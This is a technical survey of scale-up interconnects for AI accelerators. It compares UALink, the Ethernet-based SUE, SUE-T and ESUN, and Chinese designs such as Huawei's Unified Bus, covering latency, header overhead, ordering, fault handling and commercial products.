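In UALink's block collectives, an accelerator sends the switch a short description of a whole Broadcast, Reduce or AllReduce, including where the data is. The switch then issues all the reads and writes, which leaves the accelerators free to compute. Software can build AllGather from repeated Broadcasts, and ReduceScatter from repeated Reduces. The switch needs more circuitry and memory to track every group and unfinished operation. A switch may support both block collectives and the simpler level, only the simpler level, or neither, so a communication library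 for UALink also needs a version in which the accelerators do the adding.

### Why switch collectives require trust

A switch can forward encrypted data without reading it, but it cannot add numbers encrypted in the ordinary way. When tenants encrypt their collectives, the switch therefore decrypts the incoming data, performs the operation and encrypts the result. A compromised switch could read the data or return a false sum.

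Xu and colleagues report that Common 2.0 requires the switch to prove its identity and firmware state before it takes part. The tenant must then trust the switch as well as the accelerators, but not the pod controller or the cloud company's other management software. Other protected traffic stays encrypted as it passes through the switch. A tenant who does not want to trust the switch can have the accelerators do the additions instead, which creates more traffic.

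### The 128G version

The PCIe-derived version of UALink, which runs at 128 Gb/s per lane, uses the same transactions as the 200 Gb/s version but has its own link layer. Onufryk and colleagues show it running over circuits based on PCIe 7.0, so a company that already has such circuits could reuse much of its work on them.

Its drawback is lower bandwidth, since sixteen of its lanes carry only about as much as ten lanes at 200 Gb/s. It suits accelerators with modest bandwidth needs better than those competing with the fastest NVLink GPUs. The same presentation outlines a chiplet whose lanes could run at either speed, which would let a designer postpone the choice.

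### Translating addresses at the destination

In step 6 of the remote write, B translates the address it received. A cannot do this because B may be in another server, whose operating system decides where data goes in B's memory. Instead, A sends a network address, and B looks up the matching location in a table. NVLink transfers between servers also require this translation.

B keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). Each translation covers a page, a fixed-size region of memory. If a translation isn't in the TLBs, B has to search a multi-level table in its main memory.

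*Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026), by researchers at the University of Virginia and AMD, estimated the resulting delay by simulation. The simulated pods had 8 to 64 GPUs, four to a server, joined by one level of UALink switches. Each GPU had 16 four-lane links, totaling 1.6 TB/s each way. The researchers assumed latencies of 300 nanoseconds for the switch, 300 for a link and 150 for an HBM access. UALink's specification gives little detail on how to build the translation hardware, so they adapted an earlier GPU design with two levels of TLB and a five-level page table.

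All-to-All exchanges were simulated with buffers of 1 MB to 4 GB per GPU. Compared with an ideal system in which address translation took no time, the exchanges took up to 1.4 times as long at 1 MB and about 1.1 times as long at 16 MB. With 16 GPUs and 1 MB buffers, translation took up to about 30% of a request's round trip.

Small exchanges slow down the most because they end before the TLBs become useful. Sending 1 MB at 1.6 TB/s takes 0.6 microseconds, while searching a five-level page table could take 0.75 microseconds if every level required a separate access to HBM. In larger exchanges, one search serves many requests because each page in the simulation covered 2 MB.

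Larger TLBs did not solve the problem. Each GPU worked through one page at a time and rarely returned to it, so B needed only about one stored translation for each GPU sending to it. With 32 GPUs, a shared TLB with 32 entries worked as well as one with 32,768. The researchers propose fetching the translations in advance, either during the preceding computation or through software that predicts which pages the exchange will use, but they did not test either method.

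Transfers of 1 to 2 MB occur in practice. In DeepSeek's decoding calculation, for example, each device sends about 2 MB of tokens. However, the simulator ran each exchange by itself, starting with empty TLBs. A real service may reuse the same buffers from one layer to the next, with their translations already stored, so the factor of 1.4 better describes a cold start than a typical slowdown. The study also covers pods only up to a sixteenth of UALink's maximum size.

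### What a completed write guarantees

Borrill (2026), in *Link Wars*, argues that UALink underspecifies basic behaviour: what it means for an operation to complete, what order operations follow and what happens when a link briefly fails and recovers. Borrill makes similar criticisms of NVLink, RDMA and other systems, and promotes a rival technology, Open Atomic Ethernet.

"Completion" can refer to several events, which Xu and colleagues distinguish:

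- **Local completion:** A can reuse the buffer or other resources that held the data.
- **Remote completion:** B's interface or memory system has accepted the write.
- **Remote visibility:** A program running on B can see the new value.

They can happen at different times. B's memory may already hold the new value while a program on B still reads an old one from its cache.

In normal operation, UALink signals remote completion by answering every write with a status code after B has processed it, according to Jamdagni's account. A may reach local completion earlier, once its hardware has taken its own copy of the data. Remote visibility depends on B's caches and memory-access rules, which UALink leaves to the accelerator's designer. In a pod with chips from several companies, a program may therefore need an extra synchronisation step on one chip but not another.

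The consortium has also published ordering rules. Onufryk and colleagues state that requests to the same address stay in order and that completions can arrive in any order. Jamdagni says more broadly that requests stay in order between each pair of accelerators, but adds that switches may reorder transactions under certain rules.

A careful programmer would rely on the narrower guarantee. A flag that marks a block of data as ready has a different address from the data and may travel through a different switch, so it could arrive first. Accelerator A therefore has to wait for all the replies before sending the flag, as with PCIe's unordered I/O. Accelerator B may still have to discard old cached copies before it reads the block.

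Borrill's criticism is stronger on faults. Link-level retry resends damaged flits, and UALink can detect errors end to end, but Xu and colleagues report that it does not resend data end to end. After a serious error, the hardware can discard traffic or isolate the faulty part, and the switch can reset the port.

If the link fails after accelerator B has carried out an operation but before the reply reaches accelerator A, A cannot tell whether B received the request. Repeating an ordinary write is usually harmless if no other accelerator has changed the same location in the meantime, but repeating an atomic addition could add the same number twice. The published overviews explain how UALink contains such a fault, but not how a program can find out which of its unacknowledged operations took effect.

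In practice, a training job can restart from its last saved state, which removes the uncertainty but repeats some work. The gap would matter more to a program that keeps long-lived shared data in remote memory and must continue after a fault.

Borrill proposes that both ends of a link should always agree, within a fixed time, on whether an operation succeeded. This would be hard to guarantee, because two parties cannot be certain they agree if any message between them may be lost (the two generals' problem). A protocol can make disagreement rare or detect it later, but Open Atomic Ethernet is still in development, and it is not yet clear how well it would do so in a large pod.

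### Chips and switches

Companies that want to build UALink hardware can already buy some parts of a design. Innosilicon offers a set of UALink design blocks, according to Design & Reuse's *INNOSILICON Unveils Full Suite of High-Speed UALink IP*. Cadence sells software that checks whether a design follows the protocol.

Finished switches are harder to find:

- **AWS** plans a UALink switch for Trainium3.
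- **Upscale AI**, a start-up, presented a scale-up switch chip called SkyFabriX in October 2026. ServerNews' *Upscale AI представил архитектуру Token Fabric для ИИ-фабрик* (2026) lists UALink among the article's topics, which is only weak evidence that the chip supports it.
- **Marvell** has cancelled its native UALink switches in favour of Ethernet-based ones, as Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, reports.
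- **AMD** uses Ethernet underneath UALink in Helios, so that rack will not show how well native UALink links and switches perform.

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues still called both UALink's products and the evidence that they work together "emerging". The 93% efficiency and sub-microsecond round trip are therefore design figures, not measurements from a working pod.

The same caution applies to the main argument for native UALink switches. Bowman told Converge Digest that Ethernet needs three to four times as much silicon, which raises power consumption. A buyer can test that claim only by comparing finished UALink and Ethernet switches at the same bandwidth. Bowman also said that some suppliers would build dedicated UALink switches, while others would combine UALink and Ethernet.

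## Scale-up over Ethernet: SUE, SUE-T, ESUN and UALink over Ethernet

Many companies make Ethernet switches, cables and test equipment, and most data centres already use them, so Ethernet is an obvious candidate for scale-up. But ordinary Ethernet is poorly suited to reading and writing remote memory.

Long headers are one problem. RDMA traffic usually crosses Ethernet in the RoCEv2 format, which wraps each write in Ethernet, IP, UDP and RDMA headers. These headers and the error checks add 78 bytes to a 256-byte write.

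Ethernet switches may also drop packets when their buffers are full. The endpoints detect the loss only when a later packet arrives out of sequence or a timer runs out, and meanwhile a program that needs the data has to wait.

Operators can prevent most drops with priority flow control (PFC), which lets a switch pause the sender when its buffer is nearly full. But a pause stops all traffic in a class on that link, whatever its destination. Suppose accelerator A sends data to B and C in the same traffic class while several other accelerators also send to B. The switch's buffer fills with data for B, so the switch pauses A. A's data for C must then wait even though the link to C is free. In a network with several layers of switches, the pauses can spread from one switch to the next.

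Finally, Ethernet's usual error correction adds latency. An 800 Gb/s port spreads data over four blocks of 680 bytes, so the receiver has to collect 2,720 bytes before it can correct them. That takes 25.6 nanoseconds on every link, plus the time for the correction itself.

### Short headers and fixed addresses

ESUN, the Open Compute Project's specification for scale-up Ethernet links and switches, does not use IP. The IP header helps route packets through large networks that may change at any time, which is unnecessary in a scale-up domain because the operator knows every accelerator and link in advance. Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026) describes the 4-byte header that replaces 28 to 48 bytes of IP and UDP headers. This header includes a 16-bit label for spreading traffic over several links, two bits for signalling congestion and three for priority.

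ESUN keeps Ethernet's 48-bit addresses but changes how switches use them. An ordinary switch learns addresses by watching traffic, and sends a packet with an unknown destination out of every port. An ESUN switch uses a table the operator fills in beforehand, and discards packets with unknown destinations. The table needs one entry per endpoint because the switch cannot group addresses as an IP router does, but it stays small in a domain of about a thousand accelerators.

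Broadcom's SUE can also shorten the addresses. One of its formats replaces Ethernet's addresses with 16-bit or 32-bit accelerator numbers, which cuts the Ethernet header from 14 bytes to 6 or 12.

### Credits instead of pauses

Both SUE and ESUN can use credit-based flow control as defined by the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that extends Ethernet mainly for scale-out networks. Broadcom's *Scale Up Ethernet Framework* (2025) lists two advantages over PFC. Credits can support 32 traffic classes instead of eight, and the sender tracks how much buffer space each class has left, so it can direct traffic to a less busy port.

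Credits reduce the blocking of unrelated traffic but do not eliminate it, because they are normally assigned per traffic class rather than per destination. If A's data for B uses up a class's credits, A's data for C in the same class has to wait. Broadcom therefore recommends that accelerators also control congestion themselves, slowing down before the credits run out. This matters most when many accelerators start sending to the same one at once, which Broadcom calls the only performance problem possible in a network with a single layer of switches.

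### Resending over one link

Link-level retry repairs most errors so that the accelerators don't have to. On Ethernet, as on PCIe, the sender resends the damaged packet and everything it sent afterwards, a method called go-back-N. This is simple because the receiver can discard later packets instead of storing and reordering them.

The amount of data resent after an error depends on how much is in flight. At 800 Gb/s, a signal takes about 92 nanoseconds to travel along a 10-metre cable and back, during which the sender transmits about 9 KB. If the accelerators handled the same error over a round trip of 2 microseconds, SUE's upper limit, they might have to resend 200 KB.

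According to Keysight, ESUN requires switches to support both link-level retry and credits but makes them optional for accelerators. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, a presentation by Broadcom engineer Vaidya (2026), explains that the two ends of a link negotiate whether to use these features.

### Lighter error correction

SUE can also use the RS-272 code, whose blocks are half as long as those of Ethernet's usual code, RS-544. If the link does not spread data over several blocks, the receiver has to collect only 340 bytes, which takes 3.2 nanoseconds at 800 Gb/s. That saves about 22 nanoseconds per link, or 45 on a path with two links.

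The drawback is weaker protection against bursts of noise. RS-272 can repair up to seven damaged symbols (groups of ten bits) in a block of 272. Ethernet's code can repair 15 in a block of 544, and spreading data over four blocks lets it survive a burst of up to 60 damaged symbols. RS-272 therefore suits short cables with few errors, and link-level retry resends data it cannot repair.

### Names, layers and dates

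The names are easy to confuse. SUE and SUE-T run mainly in the accelerator, while ESUN describes the links and switches underneath.

| Name | Developer | Job | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUE (Scale Up Ethernet) | Broadcom | Packs an accelerator's reads and writes into packets and delivers them reliably | First published April 2025; version 1.0 at the Open Compute Project September 2025 |
| ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) | Open Compute Project | Defines headers, forwarding and link behaviour | Started October 2025; version 1.0 March 2026 |
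| SUE-T (Scale-Up Ethernet Transport) | Open Compute Project | Standardises the endpoint's job, based on SUE | Named October 2025; base specification October 2026 |
| UALink over Ethernet | Used by AMD | Carries UALink reads and writes across Ethernet switches | First Helios systems in 2026 |
| TTPoE | Tesla | Provides reliable transport over standard Ethernet | Disclosed August 2024 |

Keysight dates ESUN to February 2026, while Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics* (2026) reported the release on 10 March.

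Unlike the others, TTPoE lets the network drop packets and has hardware at the endpoints resend them, which allowed Tesla to use ordinary Ethernet switches in its Dojo supercomputer.

### A write over SUE

Suppose accelerator A writes to accelerator B's memory. Broadcom's specification describes the following steps:

1. A gives the SUE circuit a command, B's 10-bit identifier and up to 256 bytes of data.
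2. SUE puts the command in a queue for B. If other commands for B are waiting in the same traffic class, SUE packs them together, up to a limit of 4,096 bytes. It never holds a command back to wait for more.
3. SUE adds an 8-byte reliability header and a 4-byte error check. The header contains a sequence number and can also acknowledge data that has arrived from B.
4. SUE adds the network header and sends everything as one Ethernet packet. The switch forwards the whole packet to B.
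5. B's SUE circuit checks the sequence number. If it is the expected one, the circuit acknowledges the packet and passes the commands to the accelerator. If a packet is missing, the circuit rejects everything that follows until A has resent it.

A UALink switch sorts requests for different accelerators. SUE sorts them before transmission, so an Ethernet switch can forward each packet without reading its contents.

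Each SUE circuit handles 800 Gb/s, and Broadcom expects an accelerator to have several. In one of its examples, 64 accelerators with 12 circuits each connect to 12 switches with 64 ports each. Each accelerator then has 1.2 TB/s of one-way bandwidth and can reach any other through a single switch.

### From SUE to SUE-T

SUE mostly does not depend on the contents of the commands it carries, so each accelerator maker can define its own. This makes SUE easy to adopt, but it also means SUE cannot guarantee that two makers' chips will be able to interpret each other's commands. Broadcom states that SUE does not define a protocol for that purpose.

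SUE-T partly solves this problem. Xu and colleagues report that it uses the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's transaction formats for reads, writes and atomic updates. It can run over ESUN, UFH (another short header format), or ordinary UDP and IP. Accelerator makers can still add private extensions, though, and they decide when a completed write becomes visible to a program.

SUE-T can address up to about 16,000 accelerators, but it is best suited to a single layer of switches. Single-layer networks do not need its congestion control, and some can also turn off end-to-end go-back-N retransmission.

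The specifications cover failures less well. ESUN does not define how traffic should move to another path when a link or a whole plane fails, and leaves that to the transport above it. SUE-T leaves integrated failover to future work, according to Xu and colleagues. A company that builds a system from these two Open Compute Project specifications may therefore have to supply failover itself. SUE can already move traffic to another port of the same circuit, but only when its ports work in unordered mode.

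### UALink over Ethernet

With UALink over Ethernet, the accelerator still issues UALink memory operations (reads, writes and atomic updates), but sends them in Ethernet packets instead of 640-byte UALink flits. The switch needs to parse only the Ethernet header.

A system designer can therefore use UALink's operations without waiting for a native UALink switch, but does not automatically get the functions built into native switches. An Ethernet switch cannot carry out UALink's block collectives, for example, unless its maker has added support for them.

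### How much the headers matter

Xu and colleagues compare formats by dividing 256 bytes of data by the number of bytes needed to send them.

| Format | Bytes sent | Useful share |
|---|---|---|
| RoCEv2 over IPv4 | 334 | 76.6% |
| RoCEv2 over IPv6 | 354 | 72.3% |
| Ultra Ethernet's scale-out transport | at least 360 | at most 71.1% |
| SUE-T over ESUN | at least 302 | at most 84.8% |
| SUE with its shortest headers | at least 278 to 284 | at most 90.1% to 92.1% |
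| ESUN alone | at least 278 | at most 92.1% |

RoCEv2's packet format is fully public, so its figures are exact. Its headers and error checks take 78 bytes over IPv4: 14 for Ethernet, 20 for IP, 8 for UDP, 28 for RDMA and 8 for two error checks. SUE-T over ESUN needs at least 46 bytes: 14 for Ethernet, 4 for ESUN, 20 for transport and transaction headers, and 8 for error checks.

Most of the other figures are upper bounds because they count only the fields that public documents describe as mandatory. The ESUN figure leaves out the transport and the memory operation, and ESUN cannot complete a write without them. The SUE figure leaves out the command, which takes up to 18 bytes in Broadcom's interface. Including all 18 bytes lowers SUE's useful share to between 84.8% and 86.5%, which removes most of its apparent lead over SUE-T.

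The figures exclude the 20 bytes that Ethernet normally uses to separate packets. Including them lowers the useful share to 72.3% for RoCEv2 and at most 79.5% for SUE-T over ESUN. Separate acknowledgements, encryption and resent packets would reduce it further.

Packing eight 256-byte writes, each with an 18-byte command, into one SUE packet raises the useful share to about 92%. Packing also raises UALink's share, from 40% for an isolated write to as much as 93.5% in steady traffic. Ethernet is therefore more efficient for isolated writes, because its packets can be short, but the two are close on a busy network.

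Headers add little overhead to large transfers. In a packet with 4,096 bytes of data, the 78 bytes of RoCEv2 headers would take up 1.9% of the packet, and the 46 bytes of SUE-T and ESUN headers would take up 1.1%.

According to a figure from the ESUN specification cited by Keysight, losing 20% of the bandwidth in a domain of 128 accelerators reduces training performance by 5%. Using SUE-T over ESUN instead of RoCEv2 saves at most 9.6% of the bytes in a 256-byte write. If smaller changes have proportional effects and all the traffic consists of such writes, this saving would improve training performance by at most about 2.4%.

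### Broadcom's switch chips

Broadcom designed its Tomahawk Ultra switch chip for low latency. It carries 51.2 Tb/s (6.4 TB/s) in each direction, nearly twice the 3.6 TB/s of an NVLink switch chip in a Vera Rubin rack.

In Broadcom's test of its own switch, data took less than 250 nanoseconds to pass from one port to another, on every port. Vaidya's slides specify 800 Gb/s ports and the lighter RS-272 code but don't give the load on the switch. A buyer would also need to know the delay when several accelerators send to the same port.

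It agrees with the independent estimates from the APNIC Blog, which are 300 nanoseconds for link circuits, 75 for a UALink switch, and 25 more for a purpose-built Ethernet switch. If half of the link-circuit latency arises in the switch, the total for the Ethernet switch is 250 nanoseconds.

Broadcom's larger Tomahawk 6 carries 102.4 Tb/s and can have 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. A single layer of these switches could connect 512 accelerators if each accelerator used one port per switch, although each would need links to many parallel switches to get enough bandwidth. Vaidya gives no comparable latency figure for this chip.

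### AMD's Helios rack

AMD's Helios is the most prominent test of Ethernet for scale-up. The rack has 72 MI455X accelerators, the same number as NVIDIA's NVL72. Shilov (2026) warned in June that Ethernet's drawbacks could limit the rack's performance (*AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*).

In 2025, AMD advertised 260 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth for the rack, which is 1.8 TB/s each way per accelerator if the total counts both directions, as such totals usually do. NVIDIA originally announced the same 1.8 TB/s for Vera Rubin, then lowered it to 1.5 TB/s. Any drawback of Ethernet is therefore more likely to appear in latency, in small transfers or under congestion than in peak bandwidth.

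*Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026) reports that AMD launched Helios in July 2026 with an early deployment at Microsoft. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* reported on 2 December that HPE planned to ship Helios racks with 31 TB of HBM and a custom Juniper switch designed with Broadcom.

Comparing Helios with a Vera Rubin rack will show which system is faster for a given model, but it will not isolate the effect of Ethernet, because the accelerators, memory and software also differ.

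### Arista and Upscale

Two other companies announced Ethernet scale-up products in October 2026. One was the switch maker Arista, which presented an architecture called Etherlink SU-144. *Arista представила интерконнект Etherlink SU-144 для кластеров ИИ и НРС* (ServerNews, 2026) describes it as an attempt to bring Ethernet into an area where NVLink and InfiniBand have dominated. Arista also published reference designs for companies that want to build such systems, according to *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026).

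Arista (2026) names AMD, Arm, Broadcom, d-Matrix, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm as engineering partners. The list shows broad interest but not exclusive commitment, since d-Matrix also plans to use NVLink Fusion.

Upscale AI's SkyFabriX switch chip has a capacity of 115.2 Tb/s, slightly more than Tomahawk 6. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nvidia-backed Upscale takes on AI networking silos with Token Fabric* that SkyFabriX supports ESUN and standard Ethernet and is "designed for evolving protocols such as UALink", which does not make clear whether the first product will support UALink. Upscale is already running early-access tests and plans general availability for early 2027.

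SkyFabriX is a sign of progress for ESUN. In August 2026, Keysight wrote that ESUN had no commercial switches or adapters and no performance data from production systems. The specification still lacked an assigned EtherType, the number a switch uses to identify the type of header that follows.

### The case for shared suppliers and tools

Supporters of Ethernet argue that scale-up networks should benefit from an industry that already supplies the rest of the data centre. Operators can use familiar management software, and switch makers can spread their development costs over many customers. Vaidya also points out that the same links can carry both ordinary IP packets and packets with short headers.

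UALink shares some of this advantage because its 200 Gb/s version uses the same kind of electrical links and cables as Ethernet. In *Ethernet Standards for Scale-Up AI* (Ames, 2026), the design company Synopsys presents a single set of link circuits for ESUN, SUE and UALink. Ethernet adds a much larger choice of switches and software.

Backward compatibility is a stronger argument for scale-up Ethernet. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Multiple AI Scale-Up Options Emerge*, Arif Khan of Cadence explains that accelerators with scale-up Ethernet can fall back to a less efficient mode until the operator upgrades the switches. Native UALink needs a new kind of switch from the start. Khan compares this with CXL, whose adoption has been slow partly because so much equipment has to change at once.

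An older switch, however, may lack link-level retry and credits, and may not recognise the shortest headers. SUE would then have to fall back to longer headers and PFC, which brings back some of the problems its designers set out to solve. Compatibility with older switches is therefore useful for early testing and gradual upgrades, but less so for a rack that has to compete with NVLink.

### Doubts about latency

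The UALink Consortium has claimed that UALink's average latency is several hundred nanoseconds lower than Ethernet's. Semiconductor Engineering notes that the consortium's data did not include Broadcom's lower-latency switches. If data passes through Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra in less than 250 nanoseconds, a UALink switch cannot be several hundred nanoseconds faster, so most of a gap that large would have to come from the circuits in the accelerators.

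By APNIC Blog's figures, the difference is small. The 14 rounds of an eight-way ring AllReduce take 6.6 microseconds with UALink. A purpose-built Ethernet switch adds 25 nanoseconds per round, or 0.35 microseconds in total, which is about 5%. An Ethernet switch that also had to serve the scale-out network would add 125 nanoseconds per round, or 1.75 microseconds in total, which is about 27%. The choice between a purpose-built Ethernet switch and a general one therefore affects latency more than the choice between UALink and Ethernet.

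The published targets differ more than these estimates do. SUE aims for a round trip of less than 2 microseconds, and UALink for less than 1. SUE allows 10 metres of cable between an accelerator and the switch, while UALink's target assumes less than 4, but the longer cables add only as much as 110 nanoseconds to a round trip, which is part of the difference. Both targets are design goals, so they can't show how the actual latencies compare.

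NVIDIA's performance claims for NVLink are no more conclusive, because NVIDIA compares it with off-the-shelf Ethernet. Vaidya calls "commodity Ethernet" the "wrong baseline" for AI networks, a fair objection when the alternative to NVLink is a switch like Tomahawk Ultra. NVIDIA's advantage in experience is harder to dispute, because scale-up Ethernet is only now reaching customers.

### Doubts about ordering

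Keeping traffic in order is a problem for Ethernet when an accelerator spreads it over several links. SUE's strict mode keeps commands between two accelerators in order, but only within one SUE circuit. In Broadcom's 12-circuit example, a flag that an accelerator sends through one circuit could overtake the data it sends through another.

As with UALink and PCIe's unordered I/O, A can hold back the flag until all the data is confirmed, which adds a round trip. It can also send the data and the flag through the same circuit in strict mode, but that limits the transfer to one circuit's bandwidth. The problem comes from using parallel paths and isn't specific to Ethernet.

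### Doubts about interoperability

Ethernet makes it easier for a switch to work with many accelerators, but it doesn't necessarily make those accelerators compatible with one another. Vaidya's overview of scale-up transports lists SUE-T, UALink over Ethernet, Meta's version of RoCE and ULN, and allows for custom designs. Two accelerators that use different transports could connect to the same switch and still be unable to read each other's memory.

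Vaidya presents this freedom as an advantage because designers can choose their own rules for ordering, packing and load balancing. Vaidya also assumes in the slides that all accelerators in a domain are of the same kind. A cloud company that fills each rack with one type of chip may need no interoperability beyond a common switch.

Companies that want to mix accelerators in one domain also need a shared definition of reads, writes and completions. UALink has provided one since 2025, while SUE-T's base specification is only two months old.

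## Scale-up standards from China

Chinese companies have developed four scale-up designs: Huawei's Unified Bus, the ETH+ standard co-led by Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance's EthLink, and ICN from Alibaba's chip company T-Head. They share many techniques with the American designs, including credits, link-level retry and short headers. Huawei's design differs in how many accelerators it has to connect to make up for the limits of each one.

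### Export controls and weaker chips

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded a threshold for arithmetic speed and whose links to other chips could carry 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions. NVIDIA's H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, fell outside the rule because its NVLink carried only 400 GB/s by the same count. In October 2023, the bureau dropped the link threshold and tightened the limits on arithmetic, which brought the H800 under the rule. The details have changed several times since. Since 2020, foreign chipmakers that use American technology have also needed a US licence to produce chips designed by Huawei.

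Xu and colleagues list a peak of about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator, which is 79% of an H100's peak and 35% of a B200's. The 910C has 128 GB of memory, more than the H100's 80 GB, and eight 910Cs can hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. But training that model in 60 days would take 23,438 of them, compared with 8,125 B200s.

Using more chips also puts more load on the network. About 23 Ascend 910Cs match the peak arithmetic of eight B200s. If 24 of them shared a layer of Llama 3.1 405B by tensor parallelism, each would send 514 MB in a ring AllReduce of the 268.4 MB block used earlier, compared with 470 MB for each of the eight B200s. Each chip would send slightly more, and there would be three times as many chips, so the group would send 3.3 times as much data for the same work. A designer with weaker chips therefore needs a larger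 scale-up domain and cannot give each chip much less link bandwidth.

Export controls are only part of the explanation, since Google connects 9,216 TPUs in one domain without facing any such limits.

### Unified Bus: one protocol for the whole machine

Huawei intends Unified Bus (UB) to replace PCIe, the scale-up network and the cluster network with one protocol for processors, accelerators, memory and storage. Any device could then reach any other without a processor relaying the data.

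Xu and colleagues report that UB, which does not derive from Ethernet, has its own link coding and a light error-correcting code. The code adds eight check symbols to every 120 data symbols, so it can repair up to four damaged symbols in each block. UB also has an Ethernet-compliant electrical mode, which should let chip designers reuse existing link circuits.

Within a domain, UB uses 32-bit addresses, enough for about four billion endpoints, while UALink's 10-bit addresses allow 1,024. UB uses longer, 128-bit addresses, the same length as in IPv6, only for traffic between domains, so most packets can keep a short header.

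UB has a reliable, ordered transport mode and an unreliable, unordered one for traffic that can tolerate loss or is protected elsewhere. Software can also choose how UB handles congestion, resends data and spreads traffic over several paths. This flexibility lets UB run over direct links, meshes or several layers of switches, but it also means chip designers have more to build than they do for UALink, which uses a single layer of switches.

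A processor can read remote memory over UB with an ordinary load instruction. The UB controller is on the chip's internal bus instead of behind PCIe, and it turns the load into a request that skips the transport layer. For larger transfers, software queues a request and the controller carries it out in the background.

It is less clear whether code on an accelerator can issue such loads. Xu and colleagues found that public documents describe engines that move blocks of data, but do not establish that accelerators can perform ordinary remote loads and stores. Consistent with this, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes communication software that uses one kind of engine for low-latency transfers and DMA engines for high throughput.

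Huawei opened the UB 2.0 specification to the public on 18 September 2025, as the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported in *华为全联接大会* (2025). Version 2.1 of the base specification followed in September 2026.

### CloudMatrix384

Huawei launched its main UB system so far, the Atlas 900 supernode, in March 2025, before the UB specification became public. The Atlas 900 is the product behind CloudMatrix384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a domain of 384 Ascend accelerators and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng processors in 16 racks. Twelve of the racks hold a total of 48 servers, and the other four hold only switches.

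The network has two layers:

1. Each server has eight accelerators, four processors and seven UB switch chips on board. Data for another device in the same server crosses one of these switches.
2. Each of the seven switches belongs to a separate plane. It has 16 links to the second layer, one to each of the 16 switch chips in its plane.
3. Each second-layer chip has 48 ports, one for each server. Data for another server crosses three switches: one in the sending server, one in the second layer and one in the receiving server.

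The second layer can carry everything the servers send at full speed, so it is not a bottleneck when traffic spreads evenly. Its 48-port switches are full, so a 49th server would require switches with more ports or a different layout.

The system needs 448 switch chips, 336 in the servers and 112 in the second layer. A Blackwell NVL72 rack has 18. The Huawei system therefore has 1.17 switch chips per accelerator, compared with 0.25 in the NVL72, although its network also connects the processors. The two layers are connected by 5,376 links. Xu and colleagues call the fabric fully optical, but they must mean the links between servers, since the first switches are on the same boards as the accelerators. Optics let Huawei spread the domain over 16 racks, beyond the reach of passive copper, but the links fail more often.

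According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, communicating between servers rather than within one lowers bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of latency. Because bandwidth barely falls, a large transfer takes almost the same time wherever its destination is, so software can spread expert groups over many servers without the sharp drop in bandwidth that occurs between eight-GPU B200 servers.

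The paper calls the added latency negligible because most AI work depends more on bandwidth. That is reasonable for training and prefill, but less so for fast decoding, where Xu and colleagues allow 4 to 10 microseconds for a tensor-parallel collective. Several crossings in sequence, at up to a microsecond each, could use much of that time. Operators can avoid much of the delay by keeping tensor-parallel groups inside one server.

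Neither measurement covers power, where the design starts at a disadvantage. With 384 accelerators, the system has 1.85 times the peak compute of 72 B200s and 3.8 times the memory. To match the B200s in energy per operation, each Ascend and its share of the switches and optics would have to use no more than 35% of the power that a B200 and its share of the network use. The many switch chips and optical links make that harder. A buyer with cheap electricity and no access to the B200 may still find the system worthwhile.

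The machine also still uses three networks, although Huawei wants a single protocol. UB joins the accelerators and processors, and pools the processors' memory so that any server can reuse a stored KV cache. The accelerators use a separate RDMA network to reach other supernodes, and the servers reach permanent storage over ordinary Ethernet. Huawei kept these networks for compatibility with existing data centres and plans to merge them later.

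By September 2025, Huawei had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 supernodes for over 20 customers, according to Huanqiu. Huawei also announced successors with 8,192 and 15,488 accelerators. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the Ascend 950PR, the first chip of the next series, a peak of one quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth. If that bandwidth counts both directions, it is 1 TB/s each way, slightly more than a B200's NVLink. But the chip has less than a quarter of the B200's 8-bit computing speed, assuming the B200 runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Huawei is thus closer to NVIDIA in interconnect bandwidth than in computing power, and its roadmap relies on that.

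### OpenURMA: building from the public specification

Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, wrote a clean-room implementation of UB to test whether the published specification contains enough detail for outsiders to build from. The implementation relies on the public text, not on Huawei's own design, and covers UB's transaction and transport layers but not the physical and link layers underneath.

Li, of Pine AI, produced a circuit design for an FPGA card, a detailed simulator of two connected computers, and a simulation that runs Linux with a UB driver. The circuits meet their target speed of 322 MHz in the design tools and use about 14% of the card's logic. Li also built a version of RoCE with the same tools, so both protocols ran under the same assumptions.

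In the two-computer simulation, a processor fetched 64 bytes from remote memory in 500 nanoseconds with a UB load. A queued UB request took 757 nanoseconds, and RoCE took 2,186. Most of the difference comes from the controller's location, because the RoCE adapter's five trips over PCIe take 1,650 nanoseconds.

UB also stores less information about connections. RoCE keeps a record of about 512 bytes for every pair of a local program and a remote endpoint. UB keeps separate records for local programs and remote computers. With 1,024 of each, the totals are:

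- RoCE: 1,024 × 1,024 × 512 bytes = 537 MB
- UB: 1,024 × (20 + 32 + 56) bytes = 111 KB

The three UB figures are for a program's endpoint, its memory permissions and the channel to one remote computer. UB's records fit in the adapter's memory, while a RoCE adapter has to keep fetching records from main memory, which adds about a microsecond to each operation.

These advantages apply mainly to small operations and to servers that run many programs. At 16 to 64 KB, the simulated latencies were within about 5% of each other. If each of 384 accelerators ran one program and had its own adapter, RoCE would need only about 197 KB of records per adapter, which fits in the 256 KB adapter cache that Li assumes. Large AI transfers would therefore gain much less than the fourfold improvement.

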